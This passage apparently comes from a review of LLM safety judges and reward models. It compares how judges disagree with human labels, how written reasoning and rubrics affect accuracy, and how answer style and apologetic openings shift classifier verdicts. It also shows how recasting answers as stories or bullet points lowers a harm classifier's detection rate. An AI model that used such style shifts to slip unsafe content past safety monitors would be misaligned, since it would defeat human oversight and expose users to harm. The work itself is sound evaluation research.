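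Claude Opus 5 and gpt-oss-20b came much closer to the human estimates. The samples were small, so those estimates are uncertain by roughly 11 and 15 percentage points, and similar totals don't prove that judges and people chose the same answers. Weak and strong judges again differed on stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 26 compliant answers with a fictional framing in the first set. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B labelled none of them compliant, while gpt-oss-20b labelled all 26 compliant.

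Even a strong judge needs a clear policy. For example, when a user asked how to steal card details and the answer explained how to protect them, Bin Safi had to decide whether that counted as a refusal or an evasive answer. Such decisions, together with reconciling separate labelling sessions, added 16.3 percentage points to the share of answers that Claude Opus 5 did not classify as refusals, although the answers had not changed.

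Other recent tests also found large differences between judges. *Who Judges the Judges?* tested seven judges on Chinese answers from models such as Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. No judge had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms on adversarial questions. Several models produced the reference labels, and three experts checked only samples, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of multi-turn attacks, the success rates measured by Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard differed by about 30% for two of the answering models.

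The reliability of judges also varies by subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges were better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice on regulated subjects, such as finance. That study measured consistency within and between judges, without reference labels. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's comparison with human labels, every judge agreed with people less than 60% of the time on self-harm, while the best judge reached 78% on child sexual abuse material.

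Detecting refusals is easier than judging harm. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5's counts of refusals with human counts on 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.98. The answers came from only ten prompts, and matching counts can hide errors on individual answers.

### Does it help to reason first?

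Some judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with and without this step. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but judges that reasoned caught fewer unsafe texts with false alarms limited to 1%. At that limit, a guard model based on Llama 3 8B caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without it.

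The likely cause is overconfidence. In one example, the estimated risk of a harmless text rose from 9% to 99% as the judge wrote its reasoning. When wrong verdicts have scores as extreme as correct ones, a stricter limit on false alarms also removes many correct flags. The loss appears at the left end of the ROC curve, where false alarms are rare, even if the total area under the curve is larger.

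This drawback may matter less for rewriting than for blocking, because an operator who rewrites texts can often accept more than 1% false alarms. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the guard model that reasoned caught 46.0% of unsafe texts, and the gap between the two modes generally narrowed as the limit increased. The operator needs a score calculated from the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe". When QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, stated its confidence as a number instead, it caught far fewer unsafe texts at the 1% limit.

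Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found no gain in accuracy from written reasoning. Na trained the same small Llama model on the same examples with and without the reasoning, and the two versions had F1 scores of 81.35 and 81.42. A guard model with 395 million parameters and no reasoning reached 82.90, using about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard. Na's results may differ from those of Chegini and colleagues because Na trained separate versions, while Chegini and colleagues compared two ways of running their models. A model trained to reason may do worse when it has to answer immediately.

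Written criteria may help more. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 4B as an LLM judge on RewardBench's safety pairs. The model chose the better answer 84.2% of the time with a simple prompt, 87.7% with reasoning and 95.3% with a detailed rubric but no reasoning. The researchers wrote separate rubrics for each part of the benchmark, so part of the gain may come from tailoring the rubric to the test. But an operator can also write a rubric for a product's own policy, and the rubric added less computation than reasoning did.

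### Which findings apply to scalar reward models

A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of two answers can't affect their scores. It also outputs a number rather than generating a written verdict, so small numerical differences between runs should change the outcome only for scores very close to the threshold.

Sensitivity to style carries over to safety judgments. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed RewardBench items in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as by paraphrasing them or adding typos. The accuracy of a reward model with standard training fell from 84.6% to 75.3% on the safety pairs. Zang and colleagues' Reward Auditor found related losses of confidence.

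Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Its accuracy on safety pairs fell by only 5.8 points, from 78.9% to 73.1%, but it started and ended lower than the standard model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even leading reward models are sensitive to writing style, and argues that a simple overall correction can't remove the bias because style and content are too closely connected.

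Apologies could also mislead reward models, because a refusal is often the preferred answer in safety data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding superficial clues in datasets, found that apologetic refusals strongly predicted the better answer in the safety part of RewardBench 2, with an odds ratio of 161 (1 would mean no connection). A reward model that relied on apologies could therefore score well on the benchmark, though this doesn't prove that reward models do rely on them.

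The near-chance results are harder to apply to a scalar reward model, which might do better or worse than the four guard models on the same answers. An operator can test this by scoring human-labelled answers from the product and drawing an ROC curve, preferably one for all answers and another for the suspicious ones.

### What the errors do to a system that rewrites

The same error has different consequences before and after a correction.

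| Check | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| On the draft | The user gets the unsafe draft | The system rewrites a good answer |
| On the rewrite | The user gets a failed correction | The system retries a good correction or sends a refusal |

A rewriter can also change the second check's error rate by changing an answer's style. Suppose 100 corrections still contain the original harm. At the rates Eiras and colleagues measured, the HarmBench classifier would pass 14 of them if the rewriter used bullet points and 36 if it used stories.

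Style can distort an evaluation in the same way. Suppose 20% of answers are unsafe both before and after rewriting, but the rewriter turns them all into stories. With the classifier's original error rates, the measured unsafe rate before rewriting is

$$0.20 \times 0.88 + 0.80 \times 0.22 = 35.2\%$$

With its error rates on stories, the measured rate after rewriting is

$$0.20 \times 0.64 + 0.80 \times 0.14 = 24.0\%$$

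The system appears to have removed almost a third of the unsafe answers without making any of them safer. Apologies could have a similar effect. Hu and colleagues used a HarmBench classifier to compare corrections that opened with an apology to those that didn't, and ETA's corrections all began with the same phrase. The audits didn't test how either opening affects the classifiers used in those experiments, so the size of any distortion is unknown.

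If researchers know a judge's miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$, they can estimate the true unsafe rate $u$ from the measured rate $q$:

$$u = \frac{q - f}{1 - m - f}$$

For the stories, the correct error rates give (0.24 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.36 − 0.14) = 20%. The error rates from the original answers would give only 3%. People therefore need to label a sample of the rewritten answers as well as the originals.
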